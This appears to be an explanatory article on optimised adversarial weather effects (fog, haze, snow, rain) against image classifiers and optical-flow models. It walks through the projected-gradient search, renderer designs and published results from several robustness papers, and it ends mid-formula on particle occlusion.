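# Adversarial fog, snow, blur and other weather-like perturbations

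## What is an optimised weather attack?

An optimised weather attack adds synthetic fog, snow, rain or a similar effect to a digital image, with the details of the effect chosen to make a computer-vision model misread the image. The same kind of rendering software can also generate random weather, which researchers use to test and train models. They study optimised weather because it uncovers failures that random tests rarely find, and because training on those failures might help a model cope with real bad weather. The practical question behind most of this research is whether such training helps more than training on random weather, which takes far less computation.

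A model might correctly label a photograph of a road with a lorry ahead as "lorry". An attacker can alter each pixel very slightly, in a pattern that looks like faint noise. OpenAI's 2019 blog post *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* shows this kind of attack on a photograph of a black swan. No red, green or blue value changes by more than 32 on a scale that runs to 255, and a person still sees a swan, but a standard network confidently labels it as something else. Alternatively, a program can add random fog by blending a random cloud pattern into the photograph. The photograph turns greyer, but the model will often still label the lorry correctly. Optimised fog uses the same program and the same permitted amount of fog, and a person still sees a foggy road, but an algorithm shifts the thick and thin patches to wherever they do the most harm.

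*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced fog and snow attacks of this kind and compared random and optimised versions. The random ones had little effect on the classifier, while the optimised ones produced confident errors. A 2023 revision of the paper, with a longer list of authors (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), reported that the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fell from 74.8% under random snow to 3.1% under optimised snow.

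### The allowed images

A classifier f takes an image x and returns a probability for each possible label. The attacker wants to increase the loss, L(f(x), y), which grows as the probability of the true label y shrinks. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the true label is "lorry", a model that gives it a 90% probability has a loss of about 0.1, and a model that gives it 1% has a loss of about 4.6.

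The attacker may only produce altered versions of an image x that belong to the perturbation set S(x). Without this limit the task would be trivial, since the attacker could paste in a photograph of a cat. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) informally describes the set as the images that count as equivalent to x. The oldest choice is a norm-bounded set, which caps how much the pixels may change. The L∞ norm caps the largest single change, L1 caps the sum of the changes, and L2 caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. Such a cap works well for faint noise but poorly for fog, because fog brightens large areas by a lot, and a cap loose enough to allow it would also allow many changes that look nothing like weather.

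A parametric attack therefore puts the cap on the settings of the effect and leaves the pixels to follow. Kaufmann and colleagues write every one of their attacks as

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where A is the renderer, δ is the list of settings that the attacker controls, and ε is the distortion size, the bound on those settings. The perturbation set is everything A can render within the bound.

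The list δ can be short or very long. *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026), an attack on systems that retrieve information about satellite images, has five settings: the severity of the weather, the opacity of the clouds, the strength of the haze, the softness of the cloud edges and a random seed for the texture. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), also on satellite images, treats the entire fog mask as δ and smooths it after every update so it still looks like fog. When nobody can write a formula for the effect, Wong and Kolter train a neural network on pairs of clean and altered photographs, use it as the renderer and apply the bound to the network's input code.

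All of this assumes that the attack doesn't change an image's true label. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this assumption with human raters, who correctly labelled 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones (90.0% for snow). A few of the model's "errors" on attacked images will therefore be on images that people can't recognise either.

### One step of the search

The standard way to search the set is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established for pixel changes. For weather, PGD searches over δ. A made-up example with one fog setting and one pixel shows the arithmetic. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, the fog is pure white, and δ is its density, so the rendered pixel is (1 − δ)·x + δ, where x is the pixel's original brightness. In this example, x is 0.2, the current density is 0.28,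 and ε is 0.3.

1. Render the image. The pixel becomes 0.72 × 0.2 + 0.28 = 0.424.
2. Compute the loss. Say the model now gives "lorry" 70%, a loss of about 0.36.
3. Pass the gradient back. The model's own derivatives show how the loss responds to the pixel, say +0.5 per unit of brightness. The renderer's derivative shows how the pixel responds to the density, here 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Their product, +0.4, means that denser fog at this spot raises the loss.
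4. Take a step in that direction. With a step of 0.05 the density goes to 0.33.
5. Project back into the set. The limit is 0.3, so the density returns to 0.3.

A real attack does this for all settings at once, adding up the effect of each setting on every pixel it touches, and then repeats. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their fog attack for 80 steps of 0.05. In symbols, for an L∞ bound, one step is

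δ ← Π[ δ + α · sign(∇L(f(A(x, δ)), y)) ]

with the gradient taken with respect to δ, α as the step size and Π as the projection. Kang and colleagues used a targeted variant, which picks a wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label. (The formula in the 2023 revision has a minimum over the loss for the true label, where an attack of this kind needs a maximum.)

Step 3 only works if the renderer has usable derivatives, and much of the work in designing these attacks is rewriting weather effects to provide them. Using these derivatives makes the attacks much stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues compared their gradient search with a random search that tried 1,000 renderings per image. Average accuracy was 74.1% under the random search and 7.2% under the gradient search.

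### Average case and worst case

Suppose a renderer has ten fog settings, and for each test image exactly one of them makes the model fail. Average-case accuracy, the share of correct answers over all settings, is 90%. Worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the model is right at every setting, is 0%. A second model might fail at all ten settings for a tenth of the images and at none for the rest, so its average-case and worst-case accuracy are both 90%. Testing each image with one randomly chosen fog setting would give both models a score of about 90%, so it would not reveal the difference between them.

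Drawing more random settings helps when bad settings are common. If one setting in ten is bad, twenty independent draws miss the bad settings about 12% of the time. If one in ten thousand is bad, a thousand draws miss them about 90% of the time. Researchers knew about this gap between random and worst-case tests from pixel noise well before weather attacks existed. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, started from the observation that classifiers of the day withstood random noise fairly well but failed under worst-case changes.

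The two ways of training follow the two ways of counting. Write θ for the model's weights. Random augmentation looks for the weights that minimise the expected average loss,

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_δ [ L(f_θ(A(x, δ)), y) ]

with δ drawn from some fixed distribution. Adversarial training minimises the expected worst-case loss,

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(A(x, δ)), y) ]

If nine fog settings each give a loss of 0.1 and the tenth gives 5, random augmentation minimises the average loss, 0.59, while adversarial training minimises the largest, 5.

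In practice, PGD approximates the maximum. Kang and colleagues attacked every training image afresh against the current model, with ten steps for most attacks, and then updated the weights on the attacked images alone. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes several times as much computation as training with random augmentation. Danskin's theorem would justify the procedure, since it guarantees that following the gradient at the worst-case image also lowers the worst-case loss, but it requires a smooth function and an exact maximum, and neural networks trained with PGD meet neither condition. Mądry and colleagues relied on the theorem anyway and found that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

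*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes an objective between these two, training for robustness to most perturbations while allowing a small share of failures. It argues that full worst-case training is too conservative and reduces accuracy. A rule that tolerated one failure in ten would pass the first of the two fog models on every image.

It isn't entirely clear whether the average-case objective of random augmentation or the worst-case objective of adversarial training suits real weather better. Real fog isn't chosen to defeat a camera, and a driver would care about average performance over fogs in the proportions in which they occur. That favours random augmentation, provided its distribution resembles real fog. But a synthetic distribution is a guess, and a setting that is rare in it may be common on the road. Under Wong and Kolter's two tests for a learned perturbation set,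 attacks need the set to contain something close to each real altered image, while augmentation also needs the distribution to give such images a decent probability. Adversarial training can therefore tolerate wrong frequencies, but neither method can do much about weather that the renderer can't produce.

### ImageNet-C, the source of the random effects

Several weather attacks began as random effects in ImageNet-C, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

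| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG |

The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to generate random cloud-like textures, and each image gets its own cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because a model fitted to them would look more robust than it is. They supplied four others for tuning. Kaufmann and colleagues say they adapted snow, fog, JPEG and pixelation and rebuilt them in differentiable form.

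The benchmark's score is the mean corruption error (mCE). Each corruption gets a ratio, found by adding up the model's error rates at the five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mCE is the mean of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in 2019, with 66 on fog and 78 on snow. Much of that gain over AlexNet came from better accuracy on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error first, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of the image pipeline, so comparing scores from different papers also takes some care.

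The mCE measures average-case performance, and a model can score worse on it while being more accurate in the worst case. Kaufmann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained on L2 pixel changes. The adversarially trained model had a worse mCE (89.0 against 76.7) but higher average accuracy under eight optimised attacks (13.9% against 1.6%). Under random versions of those attacks, its accuracy was lower (43.2% against 55.2%), partly because the training had cut its accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 56.1%. Compared with its accuracy on clean images, it lost less to the random effects than the ordinary model did.

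Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that scores on ImageNet-C are levelling off, and that models now train on huge collections of web images, which already contain blur, fog and compression damage. A low mCE from a recent model may therefore mean only that it saw similar images in training.

### Access to the model

Step 3 of the search needs the model's gradients. An attack that uses them is called a white-box attack, and Kaufmann and colleagues assume this access to make their tests hard. An attacker without access can optimise the weather against a different model and try the result on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks are much weaker. In a test on 1,000 images, a small vision transformer averaged 69.2% accuracy under random versions of the eight effects, 60.0% under versions optimised against a ResNet-50, and 6.5% under versions optimised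 against itself. Mądry and colleagues had found a smaller gap for pixel changes on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. Their adversarially trained network kept 50.0% accuracy under a white-box attack and 64.2% under an attack from an independently trained copy. White-box results show how badly a model can fail within the set of allowed perturbations, but they give little idea of how often it will fail in natural fog, which isn't optimised against the model.

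### Why ε has no common unit

The distortion size, ε, bounds δ, which represents something different in each attack. At Kaufmann and colleagues' medium level, ε is 4/255 for L∞ pixel changes, 0.5 for fog and 15 for snow. The snow bound uses the L2 norm, while the other two use L∞. The fog scale also changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, Kang and colleagues used a different parametrisation, with values from 128 to 8,192.

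The damage done by a given increase in ε also differs between attacks. Kang and colleagues measured the accuracy of models adversarially trained against the same attack used to test them. Raising ε fourfold for pixel changes, from 8 to 32, lowered the best accuracy from 66.9% to 12.9%. Raising it fourfold for fog, from 2,048 to 8,192, lowered the best accuracy only from 68.4% to 64.7%. OpenAI's post adds that testing too narrow a range of sizes can reverse which model appears more robust. It recommends choosing the range separately for each attack, by running the attack against adversarially trained models and checking that people can still recognise the images.

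## How is fog or haze turned into an attack?

Fog attacks draw their fog in two main ways. Some lay a cloud texture over the picture, while others use a formula from optics in which fog thickens with distance. (A few build fog from separate particles, a method the next section covers along with snow and rain.)

### Cloud textures

The Fog attack of Kaufmann and colleagues uses the diamond-square algorithm from 1982. The algorithm starts with a fog value at each corner of a square and fills in the rest by subdividing the square.

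1. Set the centre of the square to the average of the four corners, plus an offset.
2. Set the midpoint of each side to the average of its nearest known neighbours, plus another offset.
3. Shrink the range of the offsets and repeat both steps on the four smaller squares, until every pixel has a value.

Suppose the top corners are 0.2 and 0.4 and the bottom corners are 0.6 and 0.8. The four corners average 0.5, so an offset of +0.1 makes the centre 0.6. The midpoint of the top side has three known neighbours, the two top corners and the new centre. Their average is 0.4, and the algorithm adds a new offset to that. After eight rounds the square is a grid of 257 × 257 values, enough to cover a typical 224 × 224 input image. The early offsets determine where the large banks of fog lie, and the later ones add wisps.

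Normally a random-number generator draws the offsets. Kang and colleagues, who introduced the attack, write only that it optimises "parameters" of the algorithm. These are most likely the offsets, because they make one fog differ from another and have simple derivatives. Every value in the texture is a weighted sum of corner values and offsets. In the example, raising the centre's offset by 0.03 raises the centre by 0.03 and the midpoint of the top side by 0.01. A full grid has about 66,000 offsets. If the attack keeps the shrinking range, the fine offsets alone can change the texture only slightly, and the result looks like cloud instead of grain.

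In the 2023 version of the benchmark, the bound on the fog settings for ImageNet is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Fog is one of eleven extra attacks that Kaufmann and colleagues offer for tuning defences and for more complete evaluations. The benchmark's main score is based on eight other attacks. The researchers' study with human raters covered only those eight, so it didn't test whether people can still recognise images under optimised fog.

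### Fog that thickens with distance

A cloud texture covers a lorry ten metres away as thickly as a hill on the horizon. Real fog hides the hill first, and the atmospheric scattering model captures this:

H = I·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

Here I is the brightness of a pixel in clear air and H is its brightness in fog. The transmission, t, is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance d or the scattering coefficient β increases, where β measures the density of the fog. A is the airlight, the brightness of the light that the fog scatters towards the camera.

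With airlight of 0.9 and β = 0.1, a dark pixel with I = 0.3 at distance 5 has a transmission of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, so H is 0.3 × 0.61 + 0.9 × 0.39, or about 0.54. Raising β to 0.2 lowers the transmission to 0.37 and raises H to 0.68. For a pixel of the same brightness at distance 1, the same change in β raises H only from 0.36 to 0.41.

Fog also lowers contrast. If two pixels at distance 5 differ by 0.2 in clear air, they differ by 0.12 at β = 0.1 and by 0.07 at β = 0.2. When A and β are the same everywhere, fog fades the patterns in the scene and brightens distant parts, but adds no new patterns.

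The derivative of H is 1 − t with respect to airlight and d·t·(A − I) with respect to density. For the pixel above at β = 0.1, these are 0.39 and 1.82, so a step of 0.01 brightens the pixel by about 0.004 in airlight and about 0.018 in density. Changing the density has no effect on a pixel that is already as bright as the airlight.

### Uniform and patchy haze in AdvHaze

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *AdvHaze*, turned this model into an attack on image classifiers. A photograph doesn't record distances, so they estimated the distances with MiDaS, a neural network that predicts depth from a single image. The attack starts from haze with A = 0.9 and β = 0.1 and changes both values over ten gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss. The steps use momentum, so each one also follows the direction of earlier ones.

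Separate bounds limit how far A and β may move from their starting values. Gao and colleagues don't state these bounds, but they give a step size of 0.01. Ten steps can't move either setting by more than 0.1, so the density stays between 0 and 0.2 and the airlight between 0.8 and 1. The two densities in the example above are therefore the attack's starting point and the densest haze it can reach.

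Gao and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. The uniform version uses one A and one β for the whole image. The patchy version gives every pixel its own A and β. This alone would make the images noisy, so the attack blurs both maps with a Gaussian filter, which takes a weighted average over nearby pixels. Each pixel has the same airlight in all three colour channels, which prevents strangely coloured haze.

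They ran both versions with full access to four classifiers dating from 2015 to 2018. They used the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and 1,000 from a 2017 competition on adversarial examples at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

| Classifier | ImageNet, uniform | ImageNet, patchy | NIPS 2017, uniform | NIPS 2017, patchy |
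|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 2.88 | 99.22 | 6.28 | 99.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.37 | 99.48 | 11.84 | 99.57 |
| Inception-V3 | 8.15 | 96.40 | 15.26 | 99.43 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.07 | 99.95 | 17.40 | 99.86 |

Gao and colleagues define the success rate as the fraction of images that the classifier misclassifies. They must have left out images that it already got wrong without haze, since a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of clean ImageNet images.

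The two versions use the same formula, starting haze and number of steps. The large difference between them comes from letting the haze vary across the image, so the attack's strength comes mostly from where it puts the haze and very little from the haze's overall density or brightness.

A made-up example with four patches of an image shows why. Suppose adding haze changes the loss by +0.5 per unit of density in one patch, and by −0.4, +0.3 and −0.3 in the others. An attacker who must use one density for the whole image gains only +0.1 per unit, because the effects mostly cancel out. An attacker who can thicken the haze in two patches and thin it in the other two gains +1.5. A 224 × 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so patchy haze has about 100,000 settings, while uniform haze has two. The blur prevents neighbouring settings from varying independently, but evidently leaves enough freedom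 for the attack to work.

Gao and colleagues don't report a test of the starting haze without optimisation, but the uniform attack gives a rough idea of how much damage it does. That attack starts from the same haze and searches for a more damaging version, so the starting haze probably fooled the classifiers on no more than a few per cent of the ImageNet images.

These classifiers therefore coped well with uniform haze in this range, including when an attacker picked the density. Real haze can be patchy, but its patches aren't placed to exploit a classifier's weaknesses. The size of the attack's patches depends on the width of the blur, which Gao and colleagues don't state, so it's hard to judge how closely these patches resemble real ones.

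### Haze compared with pixel noise

Gao and colleagues compared patchy haze with four noise attacks and with cAdv, an attack that recolours parts of an image. Most of these five attacks also succeeded on nearly every image. The noise attacks could change a pixel by at most 10/255, or about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Haze can change a pixel by much more. With the settings above, the example pixel with I = 0.3 can end up anywhere between 0.30 and 0.74, although its neighbours have to change with it. The near-perfect success rates therefore don't show that haze is as efficient as noise.

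Gao and colleagues measured image quality with NIQE, an automatic score that needs no reference image and is lower for better images. Patchy haze scored between 5.65 and 5.82, much better than FGSM, a one-step noise attack that scored between 16 and 40. It did slightly worse than cAdv and two of the other three noise attacks, which scored around 5. They consider the haze the most natural-looking of all the changes, and note that one of the noise attacks, TI-MI-FGSM, scores well despite leaving plainly visible patterns. This is a fair criticism of NIQE, but it means their own claim rests on a visual comparison of example images.

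They also tested each attacked image on the three classifiers that the attack hadn't used. On ImageNet, patchy haze fooled these classifiers on 19.6% to 46.2% of images, depending on the pair of models, and uniform haze on 2.0% to 7.4%. Averaged over all twelve pairs, patchy haze reached about 37%, compared with 44% for MI-FGSM, a noise attack with momentum. On the 1,000 NIPS images the two were close, at about 51% and 49%. The abstract's claim that haze transfers better than the other attacks is therefore only partly true, though haze optimised on another model was consistently the best attack against Inception-V3.

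The haze and recolouring attacks also tended to succeed on different images from the noise attacks, so Gao and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds. Testing a model with noise alone would miss some of the images on which haze can fool it.

### Fog over satellite images

More recent attacks add fog and cloud to satellite and aerial photographs, where both are common. The 2026 attack in *From Clouds to Hallucinations* has five settings, which give the attacker only a little more control than uniform haze does. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, from the same year, introduced FogFool, which lets the attacker change every pixel of the fog.

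The paper also reviews earlier attempts. Tang and colleagues (2023) simulated snow, fog, shadows and sun flares to attack systems that detect objects from the air, but the paper criticises the results for containing artificial shapes such as circles and triangles. Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated clouds to attack image classifiers without access to the model's gradients. They searched for effective settings using differential evolution, which tries many settings, then keeps and recombines the most successful. According to the paper, their method can't steer the classifier towards a chosen label or control the density of the clouds.

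FogFool starts from Perlin noise, another standard way to draw clouds. It places a random direction at each node of a grid and blends the influence of the four nearest nodes smoothly at every pixel. FogFool adds up six layers of this noise, each with twice the detail and half the strength of the one before. Kaufmann and colleagues have a related attack, Fractional Brownian Motion, which optimises the random directions, so its output is always Perlin noise. FogFool uses the noise only as a starting point for the fog mask, C, which it then changes pixel by pixel and blurs after each step. It renders the final image x′ from the clear image x in two blends:

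F = 0.8·C + 0.2, then x′ = 0.6·F + 0.4·x

This amounts to the scattering model with the transmission fixed at 0.4 and F as an airlight that varies across the image. Leaving out distance is reasonable for satellite images because the satellite is about equally far from everything in the picture.

The tests used eight classifiers and two image collections, UC Merced (2,100 images in 21 types of land use) and NWPU-RESISC45 (30,800 images in 44 categories, without the original "cloud" category). With random fog at the same strength, most classifiers kept over 90% of their normal accuracy. After 20 steps of optimisation, the fog made them misclassify 96.8% of the UC Merced images that they had originally classified correctly, and almost 100% of the NWPU images. Success rates were about as high when the attacker chose the wrong label in advance. In the untargeted attacks on UC Merced, ResNet-50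 labelled many of the foggy images "golf course", while DenseNet-201 often labelled them "river".

The optimisation turns mostly harmless fog into a nearly certain failure by shifting each pixel by fewer than ten brightness levels out of 255. Each of the 20 steps moves a point in the mask by at most 1/255, for a total of at most 20/255, and the two blends reduce this to 9.6/255 in the final image. The blur is also slight, with a standard deviation of 0.7 pixels, so each application barely reaches past the adjacent pixels. These settings limit the change to the pixels, although the paper presents FogFool as an alternative to norm-bounded attacks, with no explicit limit. In practice, the attack resembles lightly smoothed pixel noise on top of heavy random fog.

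The paper reports that FogFool transfers well. Fog optimised against three of the classifiers fooled the other five on an average of 83.7% of NWPU images, compared with 76.3% for the best pixel attack, TI-FGSM. On UC Merced, FogFool led by only 51.6% to 50.6%, and that lead depended on AlexNet, the oldest network in the test. TI-FGSM did better on three of the other four.

FogFool also remained more effective than PGD after the researchers processed the images to remove the attack. After total variation minimisation, a smoothing method, FogFool still fooled DenseNet-121 on 68.3% of images, while PGD's success rate fell to 23.8%. Under JPEG compression, the gap on ResNet-50 was smaller (30.1% against 21.6%).

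The paper attributes both results to the fog's smooth, large-scale structure, which different networks respond to in similar ways and filters don't remove. This is plausible, but the random fog may also contribute. The pixel attacks started from clear images, while FogFool's images had already lost 60% of their contrast before the optimisation began, which could bring a classifier closer to a mistake. Adding ordinary pixel noise to randomly fogged images would help separate the two explanations. The attack is from 2026, but all eight classifiers are convolutional networks from 2012 to 2019, so the results may not carry over to newer kinds of model.

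### Fog from a trained generator

In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) had a neural network learn from photographs how to draw fog, whereas in all of these other attacks a person decided that in advance. They used CycleGAN, a method for converting images from one collection to the style of another when the two don't show the same scenes. One network, the generator, turns sunny driving scenes into foggy ones, and another turns foggy scenes into sunny ones. Two further networks, the discriminators, are trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Training also encourages a scene converted from sunny to foggy and back to come out unchanged, which makes the generator less likely to replace the road with a different one. The foggy examples came from Foggy Zurich, a set of about 3,700 photographs taken in and around the city.

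To make the fog adversarial, Machiraju and Balasubramanian added a term to the training loss:

loss = (1 − α)·(CycleGAN loss) + α·(θ − |N(φ(x)) − N(x)|)

Here φ is the generator that adds fog, N is a model that predicts a steering angle from the image, θ is the smallest change in angle that the attacker wants, and α sets the balance between realistic fog and a large steering error. If θ is 0.5 radians and the fog changes the predicted angle by 0.2 radians, the added term is 0.3. If the fog changes the angle by 0.7 radians, the term falls to −0.2. Because θ is a constant, it has no effect on the gradient, and training continues to reward larger errors even after they pass θ. Only the CycleGAN part of the loss keeps the fog realistic.

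The search therefore happens during training, over the generator's weights, and the trained generator can fog a new image in a single pass. Gao and colleagues had rejected image-translation networks for AdvHaze because an attacker can't adjust the networks' haze during an attack. Machiraju and Balasubramanian avoid this problem by building the attack into the generator, but their fog has no density setting and no ε, so a researcher who wants a slightly milder version has to retrain the generator with a different α.

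They also replace the usual limit on pixel changes with a looser condition called task-perceptual similarity. The foggy image may look very different from the original as long as a person would still steer the same way. But the training loss doesn't enforce this condition. The discriminators check whether an image resembles the foggy photographs, and converting the image back to sunny weather checks whether the scene can be recovered, but no part of the loss measures whether a human driver could still see the road.

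## How are snow and rain turned into attacks?

Snow and rain are harder to optimise than fog because they consist of separate particles. PGD follows gradients, so it can thicken fog slightly over one pixel and thin it slightly over the next. It has no gradient to follow when choosing whether a snowflake appears, or whether it is in front of a tree or behind it.

A flake's brightness and position both vary smoothly, but brightness is easier to optimise. Suppose a flake adds b·s(p) to a pixel, where b is its brightness and s(p) is how much of it covers the pixel when its centre is at p. The derivative with respect to brightness is s(p), which is above zero wherever the flake covers the pixel, even if b is zero. An attack can therefore use the gradient to tell whether an invisible flake is worth making visible. The derivative with respect to position is b times the slope of s. It is zero if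 the flake is invisible, if it is too far away to affect the pixel, or if the pixel lies in the flat interior of a hard-edged flake. An attack can therefore use the gradient to move a visible, soft-edged flake a short distance, but not to find a much better place for it across the image.

### Snow with fixed flakes

The Snow attack of Kaufmann and colleagues places snowflakes at random and optimises their brightness. It starts from a grid of mostly zeros and applies a filter that spreads each non-zero entry into a small flake. PGD then adjusts the non-zero entries for 100 steps. It can brighten or dim flakes, but it can't add one where the grid has a zero.

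The attack limits the L2 norm of these entries, taken over all the flakes together, to 10, 15 or 25. At 15, it could change 225 flakes by 1 each or 900 flakes by 0.5 each, because 225 × 1² and 900 × 0.5² both equal 15². It could also concentrate most of the change on a few flakes in damaging places, which an L∞ bound would prevent by capping the change to each flake separately.

In the 2020 version of the attack, Kang and colleagues also optimised the direction of the snow, and flakes could fall at different angles. They made the renderer fast and differentiable by drawing the flakes' brightness from an exponential distribution. Presumably this works because the distribution gives most spots very little snow and a few spots a lot, without a hard cut-off between flake and no flake. The flakes in their example images became fainter during optimisation, so light snow in the right places did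 more damage than heavier random snow.

The 2023 version compares random and optimised snow on 1,000 images. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers in per cent. The third column of figures gives ranges because the researchers optimised the snow against each of the other three classifiers in turn.

| Classifier | No snow | Random snow | Optimised against another model | Optimised against this model |
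|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 29.2–38.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-small | 78.5 | 78.6 | 44.2–55.5 | 0.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1 | 81.4 | 63.6–65.2 | 0.6 |
| Swin-small, adversarially trained on L∞ noise | 71.1 | 71.7 | 45.0–48.4 | 3.4 |

Random snow had almost no effect on any of the classifiers, and two scored slightly higher with it than without. This snow must be very light, since the random snow in ImageNet-C lowers a ResNet-50's score by far more than 0.4 points. The comparison shows how much an attacker gains by choosing which flakes to brighten, but it doesn't show that classifiers stay accurate in ordinary snowfall.

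ResNet-50's accuracy under optimised snow is 0.1% in the benchmark's main results, compared with 3.1% in the test on 1,000 images. Its average accuracy over the eight attacks is also lower in the main results (1.6% against 13.2%), so the 1,000-image test probably used weaker attacks.

### Rain streaks from moving noise

A camera records a falling raindrop as a streak because the drop moves while the shutter is open. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) imitates this process.

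1. Draw a random brightness between 0.7 and 1 for every pixel, then keep 0.5% of the pixels as drops and set the rest to zero. An image of 299 × 299 pixels gets about 450 drops.
2. Shift the drops in N small, equal steps along the direction of the rain, and keep a copy of each drop at every step.
3. Multiply each copy by a weight and add the copies up, which gives a streak.
4. Add the streaks to the photograph.

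In slightly simplified notation, the streak from drop number p is

R_p = Σᵢ k_pi · T_iΔ(N_p), for i from 0 to N

where N_p is the drop, T_iΔ shifts it by i steps of length Δ, and k_pi is the weight of the copy at step i. With three steps of one pixel each, a drop of brightness 0.9 and weights of 0.2 brighten four pixels in a row by 0.18. Raising one of the weights by 0.01 brightens its pixel by another 0.009. Every part of the calculation has a derivative, including the shift, because the renderer interpolates between pixels.

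The attack tunes the brightness of the drops, the shift they all share, and the weights of each streak. Zhai and colleagues describe these respectively as the rain's intensity, its direction, and its brightness and smoothness. The attack caps the share of pixels that can be drops at 0.005, the length of the shift at 0.2, and the size of the weights at 0.3. It takes 20 gradient steps and keeps the rendering with the highest loss.

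Zhai and colleagues optimised rain to fool Inception v3, a classifier from 2015, on the 1,000 competition images that Gao and colleagues later used for haze. They compared the optimised rain with ordinary rain covering the same area, made with streaks from an existing database of rendered rain. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier got wrong.

| Classifier | Ordinary rain | Rain optimised against Inception v3 |
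|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.5 | 98.6 |
| Inception v4 | 43.2 | 54.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Xception | 44.0 | 62.5 |

These figures include images that the classifiers got wrong in dry weather, about 4% for Inception v3. With a fifth as many drops, the optimised rain still fooled Inception v3 on 81.5% of images, compared with 39.3% for ordinary rain of the same area.

Ordinary rain did far more damage here than random snow in the previous experiment. Optimising the rain roughly doubled the failures of the model under attack, but added only 9 to 19 points on the other three. Most of the apparent transfer therefore comes from adding any rain to the picture.

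Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference on Inception v3 to the optimised settings, not the amount of rain. The matching only partly supports this, because it equalises the area of the streaks but not their brightness, and the two kinds of rain come from different renderers. A cleaner comparison would use their own renderer with random settings.

Zhai and colleagues also tested three classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained on pixel noise. Rain optimised on Inception v3 with a method called MI-FGSM fooled these classifiers on 59.2% to 68.2% of images, while noise optimised with the same method fooled them on 7.0% to 16.3%. Training on noise evidently didn't protect them from rain, but the paper gives no figure for ordinary rain on these classifiers, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from optimisation. The attack also lowered one object detector's score on a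 driving benchmark from 74.6 to 5.6.

Thirty students rated how real the rain looked in 60 images, using a five-point scale. The optimised rain scored about as well as rain from a physics-based renderer, and better than rain from four synthetic collections. The ratings don't measure whether the students could still recognise what was behind the rain. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the physics-based rain looks more realistic in their comparison, because their method ignores the lighting of the scene and how drops bend light.

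### Particles in a three-dimensional scene

Both of these attacks draw on a single flat image, so neither would work for video, where a flake has to keep falling from one frame to the next and disappear when it passes behind a wall. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2022) presents a renderer that handles both the motion and the occlusion, and *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) extends it to rain, sparks and fog. The attacks in both papers target optical flow models, which predict how far and in which direction each pixel has moved between two consecutive frames.

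The renderer needs the distance to everything in the scene and the camera's motion, so the researchers used Sintel, a dataset that is made from an animated film and includes both. Their standard snow has 3,000 particles, which start at random points in the scene.

Each particle is a small flat image from a library, rotated by a random angle. The renderer scales it by the inverse of its depth, so a flake at depth 4 is half as wide as the same flake at depth 2. It also varies the particle's opacity with depth and simulates out-of-focus lens blur.

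To simulate motion blur in rain, the renderer replaces each particle with 20 copies along its path, each with a twentieth of the particle's opacity. The resulting streaks resemble those of Zhai and colleagues, but they also depend on the camera's movement because the path runs through the three-dimensional scene.

**Position in the two frames.** A particle with starting point p and motion m appears at

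P(p + δ₁) in the first frame and P(T(p + δ₁) + m + δ₂) in the second.

T accounts for the camera's movement between the frames, and P projects a point in the scene onto the image. The attacker controls two offsets, δ₁, which moves the particle in both frames, and δ₂, which moves it only in the second and so changes its apparent speed. The projected point usually falls between pixels, and the renderer interpolates so that a tiny movement changes the image only slightly.

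**Occlusion.** A strict rule would show a flake in front of a surface and hide one behind it, which brings back the problem of the missing slope. Schmalfuss and colleagues use a gradual transition instead:

V = 1 / (1 + exp(β(d − D)))

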